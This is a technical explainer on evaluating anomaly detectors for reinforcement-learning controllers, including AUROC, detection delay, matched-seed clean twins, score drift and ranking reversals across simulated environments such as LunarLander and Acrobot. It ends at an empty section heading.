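# Testing anomaly detectors for learned controllers with held-out scenarios and shifted conditions

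## Anomaly detectors for learned controllers and how they are scored

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions that a program acquired through training, rather than one an engineer wrote by hand. Most come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error against a numerical reward, and researchers call the resulting rule a policy. A policy that lands a simulated spacecraft or walks a simulated robot very well is not guaranteed to work outside its training conditions. A worn motor, a failing sensor or a crosswind may ruin its performance without outward warning. Engineers therefore often pair the controller with an anomaly detector, a second program that scores every timestep, with higher scores for stronger evidence that something has changed, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers often call this out-of-distribution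 (OOD) detection.

Papers that propose a new detector usually show it outperforming older ones on a few simulated tasks. How well these results carry over to other tasks and faults depends on how the test is designed.

### A simulated lander

LunarLander is a small physics simulator in which a craft must land on a pad. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes the state as eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, the velocity in each direction, tilt, angular velocity, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. At each timestep the policy picks one of four actions: fire the left engine, fire the main engine, fire the right engine, or do nothing. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push. Rewards are higher for slow, upright flight close to the pad. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. A run that scores 200 or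 more counts as a solution.

The dynamics are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. Here the rule depends on gravity, engine thrust and, if the user turns it on, wind. Turning on the wind changes the dynamics but leaves all eight readings accurate. A rollout is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one run of the policy.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a detector benchmark on this simulator. Their policy averaged about 230 points over 30 episodes. They fitted eight detectors on 30 clean rollouts of up to 500 steps, then used them to score 20 rollouts for each of nine kinds of fault. Every fault started at step 166.

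### Faults travel round the loop

A controller's actions affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. Suppose one of the lander's side engines jams on. At first the push is slightly wrong and every reading still looks ordinary. Then the craft tilts, the policy commands a correction that the jammed engine does not carry out, and dozens of steps later the craft reaches speeds and angles that never occurred in training. When Mittag and colleagues simulated an actuator stuck in this way, the best of their eight detectors was one that measures how common each state is. They caution that this detector responds to the fault's later consequences, not to the actuator fault itself. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the consequences accumulate. A robot drives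 over a shelf that someone has moved, and the products that fall off block the way and damage the robot.

A controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) disturbed a policy that balances a pole on a cart, in some cases by doubling a physical quantity. The policy corrected so well that its reward fell by only 2%. The cart stayed among states it had often visited in training, so detectors that look for rare states had almost nothing to detect.

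That example separates three things that the literature often calls by one name. An unusual input is a reading unlike those in training, such as a noisy altitude sensor. Changed dynamics means that the same state and action now lead somewhere else, as when gravity rises. Task failure means that the craft crashes or misses its target score. Any of them can occur without the others. The cart had changed dynamics but familiar inputs and no failure, while an unlucky initial push might crash a lander in which nothing is broken. The terms in use do little to distinguish the three. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) has "dynamics" in its title, yet half of the anomaly types in its benchmark corrupt sensors. Haider and colleagues reserve the term OOD for severe changes to the task's underlying rules and treat sensor noise separately.

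Researchers disagree about what an alarm is for. Haider and colleagues want one only when the policy's performance is likely to suffer, so they would not count silence after a 1% change in body mass as an error. Müller and colleagues want the detector to report unfamiliar conditions even when the policy can handle them, and leave it to a later step to decide which are dangerous. An alarm for an unfamiliar but harmless change is therefore a false alarm under the first view and a correct detection under the second.

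### Four families of detector

The oldest approach measures how far a state lies from the states in clean rollouts, or how rare it is among them. The Mahalanobis detector in OOD-RL-Bench computes

$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu),$$

where $x_t$ is the state (or a longer vector that includes the action), $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean data, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. The covariance matters because a fast descent is ordinary high up and alarming just above the pad. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same distance to the activations in the policy network's second-to-last layer. They fit one mean and covariance per action, take the distance to the nearest, and set the threshold from a chi-squared distribution,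 which is correct if the activations are Gaussian. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the distance, computed in a compressed representation of the sensor readings, to switch between two controllers. Detectors of this family should miss any fault that keeps the system among familiar states, for instance a delayed sensor that reports a genuine state from ten steps ago.

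A second family learns to predict the next state and scores the error of the prediction. Its best-known member is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, from Haider and colleagues. They train five neural networks on clean transitions, each from a different starting point and on a different resample of the data. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state. PEDM draws 200 guesses from each network's distribution, compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows, and keeps the smallest error:

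$$z_t=\min_{b\le 5,\;k\le 200}\;\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\left(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1}$ is guess $k$ from network $b$, and $|s|$ is the number of state components, eight for the lander. Because the score takes the minimum error, one good guess in a thousand is enough to make a transition look normal. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum beat the mean, median and maximum. With unlimited guesses it would shrink towards zero even for broken dynamics, though they did not see this at 200 guesses per network. They also tried scoring the spread of the guesses instead of their error, which did no better than chance on the pole-balancing task. They conjecture that the networks tend to make the same confident mistake. PEDM should miss changes whose effect within a single step is smaller than the model's ordinary error, such as very slow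 sensor drift.

Window detectors summarise the last several steps with statistics such as the mean, variance, slope or autocorrelation, and check whether the summary is unusual. The earlier DEXTER computes 794 statistics per state variable. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two, the window's mean and a measure of how closely its latest value resembles the others, and reports better accuracy with a roughly 600-fold reduction in computation. A window detector is likely to miss a glitch much shorter than its window, and any change that its statistics do not record. DEEDEE scores each state variable separately, so it would probably miss a fault that changed only how two variables move together.

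Cumulative sums, or CUSUM, go back to a 1954 paper on industrial inspection by E. S. Page. The method takes some running quantity $e_t$, such as a prediction error, and adds up its excess over the clean average $\nu$ plus an allowance $k$, never letting the total fall below zero:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

Suppose the clean average error is 1 and CUSUM's allowance is 0.5. A fault that raises the error to 2 and holds it there adds 0.5 to the running total at each step, so the total reaches a threshold of 5 on the tenth step. A single error of 4 raises the total to 2.5, and five ordinary steps bring it back to zero. CUSUM should therefore miss brief faults. It can also serve as a second stage after another detector, as in Danesh and Fern, who use it to turn prediction errors into alarms.

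### AUROC, false positives and delay

For example, one detector might produce ten scores, five from a faulty rollout and five from a fault-free rollout at the same timesteps. Later sections call the fault-free rollout a clean twin if it shares the faulty rollout's random seed.

| Steps since the fault began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free rollout | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
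| Faulty rollout | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous score exceeds a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. The five faulty and five clean scores in the table form 25 pairs. The faulty scores 5, 5, 6 and 9 each exceed all five clean scores, which contributes 20 to the count. The faulty 3 exceeds three clean scores, ties with one and is below the 4, which adds 3.5. The AUROC is therefore 23.5/25, or 0.94.

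The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of clean scores that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous scores. With only five anomalous scores, the threshold must catch all five, because catching four would give only 80% recall. That requires a threshold of 3, and two of the five clean scores are at or above it. The rate is therefore 0.40, entirely because of one weak anomalous score.

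Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of the fault to the first alarm. Measuring it requires a specific threshold, which the designer must choose using only clean rollouts. Suppose the highest score on a separate set of clean rollouts was 7, from a hard touchdown, and the designer sets the threshold at 8. The faulty rollout first reaches the threshold at step 4, with a score of 9, so the delay is four steps and the alarm comes at the end of the recording.

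If the faulty 3 were a 5, every anomalous score in the table would exceed every clean one. AUROC would be 1 and the false-positive rate 0, but the alarm would still come at step 4. Moving the 9 to the front of the row would cut the delay to zero without changing AUROC, which does not depend on the order in which scores arrive. Lowering the threshold to 5 would also shorten the delay, but it would cause a false alarm on that hard touchdown.

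Mittag and colleagues found the same thing at full scale. These are their averages over the nine faults for five of the eight detectors, with AUROC and the false-positive rate computed against clean scores from the same timesteps:

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay in steps (ceiling 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
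| Density of states | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM ranks best but was the slowest of the eight detectors to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile, so differences in the delay column reflect the threshold rules as much as the detectors. Haider and colleagues had already found problems with the maximum rule. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. On the pole-balancing task, with episodes of 200 steps, the maximum gave 0.92 and a threshold at the mean clean score gave 0.62. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, the maximum gave 0.60 and the mean 0.83. The maximum rises as clean data are added because more data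 contain more unusually high scores.

A short delay is also weak evidence that a detector works well, because a program that raised an alarm at every step would have a delay of zero. One of the nine faults exaggerated the craft's movements only while the main engine fired. CUSUM was the fastest detector on that fault, with a delay of 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.636, but its delay was 334 steps, the maximum, which the benchmark records when a detector raises no alarm.

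### Where the benchmarks came from, 2021 to 2023

Danesh and Fern wanted to create a shared test of changed dynamics for the field. They trained a policy for each of seven standard environments, including LunarLander, and recorded 10,000 clean rollouts per environment and 1,000 for each anomaly type. Four types corrupt sensors through random noise, shutdown, miscalibration or slow drift. The other four alter the dynamics through wind from either side, changes in gravity, or changes to the machine's own parts. They chose anomalies mild enough that the policy would not crash soon after onset, because a crash is trivial to detect and the goal was to raise the alarm before one happened.

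Danesh and Fern's detectors, all based on prediction error, did clearly worse on changed dynamics than on sensor faults. On LunarLander, the average AUROC over four prediction models was about 0.92 for sensor faults and 0.80 for changed dynamics. The detectors also raised false alarms at roughly one in ten clean timesteps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too high for practical use.

A year later, Müller and colleagues argued that most work in the area was ordinary pattern recognition on data generated by a policy. One of their examples is a Mahalanobis detector like the one Zhang and colleagues built, which scores each observation separately and is tested on noise, adversarial perturbations or frames from a different Atari game. A computer-vision model could probably detect a frame from the wrong game without any information about the control task. They called for tests with anomalies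 that follow the environment's own logic and change over time, such as road workers who occasionally appear on a route, and for detectors that raise few false alarms and respond with little delay.

They credited Danesh and Fern with a step in that direction but described the benchmark as containing only sensor noise, as Haider and colleagues later did. This is inaccurate, because the benchmark as Danesh and Fern described it also includes wind, changed gravity and altered parts. The broader complaint still holds, since a new gravity constant is about as easy to specify in advance as sensor noise.

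Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM in 2023, along with new tests on four simulated control tasks. The tests changed body mass, scaled, shifted or added noise to the actions, or pushed the robot with an outside force. Minor versions altered a quantity by 1% and severe ones by up to 100%. PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across the tasks under severe changes and stayed near chance under minor ones, as the researchers thought it should. On the pole-balancing task PEDM scored 0.96 and the next best detector 0.65, but on HalfCheetah PEDM tied at 0.93 with a plain nearest-neighbour distance computed on the state, action and next state together. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, PEDM did better than the older prediction-error detector in three environments and worse in four. Haider and colleagues took the older detector's figures from the original publication because they could not reproduce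 them.

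## What a comparison on matched seeds shows

A simulator takes its chance events, such as the lander's initial push, from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Researchers who test detectors reuse seeds for two purposes. First, they score two detectors on the same rollouts so that neither gets an easier set, which makes the estimate of one detector's gain over the other more precise. Second, they pair each faulty rollout with a clean twin from the same seed, which gives them a fault-free score for every step of the faulty run. They use the twin to correct an error that collecting more rollouts would not remove.

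### Two detectors on the same rollouts

Let $A$ and $B$ be the AUROCs of two detectors on the rollout from a randomly chosen seed, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The gain on that seed is $A-B$, and expanding the square gives its variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive when seeds that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, which is common. For example, if an engine jams on when the policy would have fired it anyway, there is little for any detector to find. If each detector had its own rollouts, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

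Suppose the two detectors' AUROCs each have a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds, and their correlation is 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.00576, so the variance of the gain is 0.0128 − 0.01152 = 0.00128. Over ten seeds, the standard error of the average gain is √(0.00128/10), or about 0.011. With separate rollouts it would be √(0.0128/10), or about 0.036. An average gain of 0.03 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.056 on shared rollouts and −0.045 to 0.105 on separate ones. Matching the precision of ten shared rollouts would take 100 separate rollouts per detector.

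Matching seeds helps most when the two detectors are nearly the same program. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their detector, ACTI, scores transitions with learned probability models that take the controller's action as an input, and a variant leaves the action out. The average AUROC was 0.958 for ACTI (95% interval 0.953 to 0.963) and 0.949 for the variant (0.944 to 0.953), so the intervals touch. The interval for the paired difference was 0.008 to 0.011. Two unrelated sets of runs with the same spread would have given an interval roughly four times as wide.

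Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) cites a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall for it. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applied it to a simulated economy of 100 households, run with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. Under one of three training objectives, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The estimate was the same in both analyses because averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's.

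Sharma had to run the economy twice per seed, and the outcomes of the two runs had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. Detectors that only read recordings are easier to compare, because two of them can score exactly the same events. If an alarm hands control to a backup controller, however, the flights differ from the first alarm onwards, and the detectors no longer score the same events.

A negative correlation makes the paired comparison less precise, as Sharma notes. It could arise between a density detector, which does well when a fault throws the craft into rare states, and a detector that does well only while the states stay familiar. With a correlation of −0.3 in the example above, the standard error would be 0.041, and ignoring the pairing would understate it as 0.036. At zero correlation with ten seeds, pairing widens the interval by about 8%, because the paired analysis has 9 degrees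 of freedom and the unpaired one has 18, although Sharma describes pairing in this case as having no downside.

Sharing rollouts does not make the estimate of either detector's own AUROC more precise. In the example, each AUROC still has a standard error of 0.08/√10, or about 0.025, more than twice the standard error of the gain. A paper can therefore establish that one detector beats another while leaving both AUROCs quite uncertain.

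Matched seeds can also make the difference on one quantity more precise without doing the same for other quantities computed from the same runs. Sakib constructs an example from reinforcement learning in which several attempts at a task share their random grading errors. Sharing the errors cut the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but raised the variance of the training update computed from those rewards from 0.0026 to 0.0058. A researcher who reports both detection delay and AUROC should therefore compute the paired uncertainty for each.

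### Scores that rise without a fault

The simplest way to test a detector on a faulty rollout is to compare its scores before and after the onset, but the resulting AUROC is easy to misread because scores also change during clean rollouts. The lander is falling freely at step 50, and at step 400 it is near the pad or standing on it. Mittag and colleagues observe that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a rollout, especially near ground contact, and call this score drift.

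An extreme case is a detector whose score is the step number. If a fault starts at step 166 of 500, all 334 later scores exceed all 166 earlier ones. The raw AUROC is therefore 1, even though the score uses no information about the craft.

For OOD-RL-Bench, their LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues measured drift with a null test. They took clean rollouts, labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous although nothing had gone wrong, and computed the AUROC. Without drift it should be about 0.5. The highest null score, 0.812, belonged to a detector called Lyapunov divergence, after the exponents that measure how fast nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate. It searches the clean data for the short stretch of flight $y_j$ most similar to the current one $y_t$ and measures how fast the two move apart over the next $H$ steps:

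$$z_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\lVert y_{t+h}-y_{j+h}\rVert+\varepsilon}{\lVert y_t-y_j\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Evidently this rate differs between the early and late parts of an ordinary landing.

Five more of the eight detectors, including PEDM, had null scores between 0.64 and 0.68. The density detector scored 0.376, well below chance, because states late in a clean rollout are more common than those at the start. A raw comparison would underrate this detector, since the downward drift would offset part of any rise caused by a real fault.

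### The matched-time protocol

OOD-RL-Bench controls for drift by comparing each faulty rollout with its clean twin over the same timesteps. Mittag and colleagues first fit the detectors on the 30 clean rollouts. They then take the 20 test rollouts for each fault, whose seeds were not used in fitting, and proceed as follows.

1. Give each faulty rollout a twin. Five of the faults are edits to the recorded observations, and for these the unedited recording is the twin. The other four act on the craft in flight, so the twin is a separate run from the same seed with the fault switched off.
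2. Score both recordings with every detector and keep only the steps from the onset at 166 onwards, which leaves 334 faulty scores and 334 clean ones.
3. Compute the AUROC for each pair of recordings and average over the 20 pairs.

Under this procedure the step-number detector produces two identical sets of scores, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The change makes a large difference for one of the real detectors. The table shows averages over the nine faults and the null score on clean rollouts. The last column shows scores under another correction that Mittag and colleagues define, which takes less work: the raw AUROC minus the null AUROC, plus 0.5.

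| Detector | Null | Raw | Matched | Raw − null + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.539 | 0.589 |
| PEDM | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.755 to 0.795 |

PEDM scores highest on both the raw and the matched figures, though its score is 0.061 lower on the matched ones. Lyapunov divergence is only 0.034 behind PEDM on the raw figures, but 0.335 behind on the matched figures, where it is barely better than guessing.

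The correction that needs no twins understates PEDM's performance because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If every score after a fault is higher than every clean score, the raw AUROC is 1 with or without drift. Subtracting the 0.16 by which a null score of 0.66 exceeds the chance level of 0.5 would then reduce it to 0.84, even though drift had contributed nothing. Mittag and colleagues recommend the correction only as a diagnostic alongside the raw figure.

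Drift was common beyond LunarLander. When Mittag and colleagues repeated the null test in the six-environment study, eight of the fifteen detectors separated the early and late parts of clean rollouts. These included PEDM, CUSUM, the window statistics and ACTI, even though ACTI's score already measures deviation from the usual clean value at each timestep. Ensemble disagreement, which scores how much several prediction models differ, passed the test in this study but had a null score above 0.64 on LunarLander in the earlier one. Whether a detector drifts therefore seems to depend partly on the environment and the policies.

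In the same study's pilot, which used a single policy and the raw comparison, giving the detector the controller's action appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main experiment, which used clean twins and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Both the comparison and the number of policies changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to drift alone.

Matching also leaves some of the drift in the scores. AUROC compares each faulty score with all 334 clean scores, and only one of those comes from the same timestep. Suppose a fault adds 10 to the score of the step-number detector. Every faulty score is higher than the clean score from its own step, yet the AUROC is only about 0.53, because the scores drift by more than 300 over the rollout. This drift makes a detector look less sensitive than it is. Calibrating the score separately at each timestep can recover some of the loss. When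 Mittag and colleagues did this for ACTI, instead of using one calibration for the whole rollout, matched AUROC rose by 0.009 and alarms came about 16 steps earlier.

They also checked whether the protocol was so strict that it removed real evidence. For each faulty rollout and its twin, they kept the scores fixed and randomly exchanged the labels "faulty" and "clean" within blocks of 25 steps. They repeated this a thousand times to estimate the AUROC expected if the labels meant nothing. All fifteen detectors scored higher than that by a statistically significant margin, but even a weak detector can pass this test. Lyapunov divergence passed with an average AUROC of 0.630, and it scored 0.439 in one of the six environments, a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

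### Whether the twins share their luck

Two runs can start from the same seed and still have different chance events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simulated epidemic and a vaccine that has no effect. The random number generator supplies its numbers in a fixed order. In the vaccine scenario, the program uses one extra number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protected them. From then on, every event uses a different number than it did without the vaccine, so infections and recoveries diverge between the two runs.

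A fault can also change the wind in a lander simulation. Suppose an engine sticks at random moments, and the program that simulates the fault draws its random numbers from the generator that also produces the wind. After step 166, the faulty lander meets different gusts than the fault-free lander run on the same seed, so part of the difference in their scores comes from the wind.

Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

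$$U_e=g(s,\text{event}_e).$$

With this rule, the gust at step 210 is the same in both runs, whatever happened before it. An older remedy gives each type of event its own sequence of random numbers. An engine fault would then leave the wind unchanged, but an extra gust would still shift the numbers used for all later gusts. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes a disease simulator that aligns the numbers by person, decision and timestep, and can switch back to a single shared generator for comparison.

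Misaligned random numbers do limited damage to a detector test because, as Buffalo and colleagues point out, each scenario taken alone is still a valid sample of what could happen. If a fault had no effect, twins with unrelated gusts would still draw their scores from the same distribution at every timestep, and the AUROC would average 0.5. Comparing twins at the same timesteps is therefore enough to control for drift. The shared seed reduces noise and lets a researcher attribute the difference within a single pair to the fault.

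Running the fault at zero severity is one check that the random numbers are aligned. Mittag and colleagues did this and recovered the clean rollouts exactly. Buffalo and colleagues caution that passing this test does not prove the numbers are aligned in general. A real fault may change how many random events occur, for instance by making the policy fire its engines more often, and this would shift the sequence only when the fault has some effect.

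### How far a matched result reaches

Comparing each faulty run with a clean run on the same seed removes a real error, and most problems with matched results come from interpreting them too broadly. When a fault acts in flight, the two craft soon reach different states even if their random numbers are identical. By step 300, one may be standing on the pad while the other is tumbling. Mittag and colleagues state that they deliberately include these consequences in their matched figures.

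Some consequences of a fault are trivial, however. If a headwind delays the landing by 50 steps, the faulty craft is still flying during those steps while its twin stands on the pad. Any score that depends on leg contact will separate the two, even though there is nothing abnormal about a lander that is still in the air. A high matched AUROC shows that the flight differs from what it would have been without the fault. To find out whether it also differs from ordinary slow landings, a researcher has to compare it with other clean rollouts as well. The five faults that only edit a recording avoid this problem, since both versions describe the same flight. But a policy would react to the corrupted readings from a real sensor fault, and in those rollouts it never did.

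A deployed detector has one stream of scores, no matched flight to compare it with, and one threshold for every flight, whereas the benchmark computes AUROC separately for each matched pair. For example, a detector might score about 10 on a clean flight and 12 on a faulty one in gusty weather, and about 2 and 4 in calm weather. Each pair alone has an AUROC of 1, but pooling the four scores lowers it to 0.75 because the faulty flight in calm weather scores below the clean flight in gusty weather. A threshold of 11 would miss the fault in calm weather, and a threshold of 3 would raise a false alarm on every clean flight in gusty weather. Mittag and colleagues therefore describe matching as a way to evaluate detectors, and say that practical use also requires threshold calibration, delay analysis and false-alarm monitoring.

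The results also depend on the mix of faults. PEDM's average in OOD-RL-Bench is only 0.035 higher than the window statistics' average. In the published figures for individual faults, PEDM leads by about 0.10 on average on four of the nine faults (delayed readings and three kinds of altered dynamics). It must therefore trail by about 0.02 on average on the other five. A benchmark with two more sensor-noise faults and two fewer dynamics faults could put the window statistics first, even with the same lander and detectors.

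The results also depend on the controller. All the OOD-RL-Bench figures come from one trained policy in one environment. A second policy might land more steeply or hover longer, which would change both the clean data and the effects of each fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore treated each policy as a single observation in the later study. Rollouts from one policy share its behavior and the detectors fitted to its data, so counting them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. More seeds cannot make up for a lack of policies or environments. With 1,000 shared rollouts instead of ten, the standard error in the earlier example would fall from 0.011 to about 0.001, but it would still apply only to the gain for that policy, environment and set of faults.

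## Why a gain can vanish in another environment

Papers on detectors usually report a gain as a single number, but its value depends on where the researchers measured it. Let $e$ stand for an environment together with its policies, its faults and the clean rollouts that the detectors learn from. The gain of detector A over detector B is then a function of $e$:

$$g(e)=\mathrm{AUROC}_A(e)-\mathrm{AUROC}_B(e).$$

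Suppose a researcher runs $n$ seeds in the reference environment $e_0$, where the detector was developed, and averages the gains to get $\bar g_n(e_0)$. The distance from that average to the gain in some other environment $e_1$ has two parts:

$$\bar g_n(e_0)-g(e_1)=\big[\bar g_n(e_0)-g(e_0)\big]+\big[g(e_0)-g(e_1)\big].$$

The sampling error in the first bracket shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the difference between the two environments in the second bracket does not depend on $n$. The definition of AUROC does not require the two gains to have the same sign.

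### An example with Gaussian scores

Suppose both detectors produce normally distributed scores with variance 1. In the reference environment, A averages 0 on clean rollouts and 2 on faulty ones, while B averages 0 and 1.6. The difference between a faulty score and an independent clean one has variance 2, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{faulty}}-m_{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

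where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives 0.921 for A and 0.871 for B, a gain of 0.050.

If A measures how much the craft shakes and the new environment has gusts, clean flights will shake too, which raises A's clean mean to 1. A jammed engine shakes the craft much harder than the wind does, so A's faulty mean stays at 2. A's AUROC falls to 0.760 while B's stays at 0.871, so A's gain of 0.050 over B becomes a loss of 0.111.

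Suppose instead that the new craft has a rougher motor, which adds 1 to every score that A produces. A's AUROC stays at 0.921, because the clean twins fly the same craft and their scores also rise by 1. But if the designer set the alarm threshold at 1.645 in the reference environment, the share of clean scores that trigger a false alarm rises from 5% there to 26% on the new craft.

| A's scores | AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Faulty steps caught, old threshold | Faulty steps caught, threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
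|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (means 0 and 2) | 0.921 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Clean mean raised (1 and 2) | 0.760 | 26% | 64% | 26% |
| Both means raised (1 and 3) | 0.921 | 26% | 91% | 64% |

The designer of the rough-motor craft can recover the original performance in full by using fresh clean rollouts to reset the threshold. In the gusty environment, resetting the threshold reduces false alarms only by missing more faults. B catches 48% of faulty steps at a 5% false-alarm rate, so A is now clearly the worse choice.

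### Window statistics against PEDM in six environments

Differences between real detectors reverse by larger amounts than this. In their six-environment study, Mittag and colleagues scored window statistics and PEDM on the same four faults in every environment, against clean twins at the same timesteps. The environments include Acrobot, where the policy must swing up two hinged rods by driving the joint between them, and two simulated walking robots, Ant and Humanoid. The table gives mean AUROC over ten policies with 95% intervals, along with differences calculated from the published means.

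| Environment | Window statistics | PEDM | Difference (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.913 [0.898, 0.934] | 0.885 [0.873, 0.899] | +0.028 |
| Breakout | 0.879 [0.875, 0.882] | 0.805 [0.795, 0.815] | +0.074 |
| Ant | 0.964 [0.959, 0.969] | 0.961 [0.952, 0.968] | +0.003 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.962 [0.958, 0.967] | 0.969 [0.965, 0.972] | −0.007 |
| Humanoid | 0.974 [0.971, 0.977] | 0.981 [0.979, 0.984] | −0.007 |
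| Acrobot | 0.698 [0.694, 0.702] | 0.904 [0.901, 0.906] | −0.206 |

Tests on LunarLander and Breakout alone, with ten policies per environment, would have supported recommending window statistics. On Acrobot, however, the window-statistics detector loses by 0.206, and the intervals are far apart. The LunarLander intervals overlap very slightly, but the lead there is probably real, because even treating the two detectors as independent gives a rough interval of 0.006 to 0.050 for the difference.

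Averaging over environments does not settle which detector is better, because the winner depends on whether Acrobot is included. PEDM leads by 0.019 on the average of all six environments, but window statistics would lead by 0.018 without Acrobot.

The mixture of faults cannot be the whole explanation, because the order of the detectors also reverses for a single fault. Mittag and colleagues tested one that multiplies every change of state by a constant, as if the machine had become lighter or its motors stronger. In Breakout, window statistics scored 0.917 and PEDM scored 0.727, but in Acrobot, window statistics scored 0.621 and PEDM scored 0.948. The sizes of these swings call for caution because Mittag and colleagues chose the fault strengths separately for each environment, so a "strong" fault in Breakout may not match a strong one in Acrobot. Within each environment, however, both detectors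 faced the same faults, so their order is a fair result.

Detectors can also change rank when the simulator stays the same. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM outperformed window statistics on LunarLander, 0.874 to 0.839, whereas window statistics lead in the table above. Much of this reversal probably comes from the choice of faults, because the later comparison in the table includes none of the four on which PEDM had led. On the other five faults in OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM trailed by about 0.02 on average, close to its 0.028 deficit in the table. The later study also used new policies and different fault strengths, so the similarity between these deficits may be partly luck.

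These comparisons are also easier than deployment would be, because Mittag and colleagues refitted every detector for each policy in each environment. They tested whether a method works elsewhere after refitting, and even then it may well not. A detector fitted on one machine and moved to another without refitting has a harder task.

### Changed clean behavior

The gain disappeared on the gusty lander because ordinary flights began to look unusual. Window statistics may have lost their gain on Acrobot for a similar reason. Acrobot's hinged pendulum swings through most of its range even when nothing is wrong, so the mean and spread of a short window vary widely, and a faulty window must be very unusual to stand out. Each step still follows simple mechanics, which a prediction model can learn.

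The other detectors' results fit this account fairly well. Mahalanobis distance, which also uses only states, had its worst result on Acrobot, 0.645, compared with 0.959 on Humanoid. A plain one-step prediction model with no ensemble scored 0.905 on Acrobot, almost the same as PEDM. But Mittag and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and AUROC alone cannot show the cause, because a rise in clean scores and a fall in faulty ones affect it in the same way.

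Research on image recognition offers clearer evidence. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, first with natural photographs as the clean domain and then with pictures of tissue. The clean domain is the kind of picture the system is supposed to handle, and the detector should flag everything else. Every detector worked on photographs. On tissue, several that rely on the model's confidence fell below an AUROC of 0.5 because they scored ordinary tissue as more anomalous than outliers. Detectors based on density, including Mahalanobis distance, still worked.

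Averaging several detectors to cancel their errors can fail. In the tissue domain, *SABRE*'s equally weighted average stayed near chance because a detector with inverted scores cancels one that works. *SABRE* proposes a method for choosing detectors, so its evidence that the choice matters could be biased, but *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports the same instability on a larger scale. Across seventeen clean domains, three vision-language models and seven detectors, the detector rankings reversed repeatedly, and every detector failed on at least one domain.

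### Evidence in a channel the detector does not use

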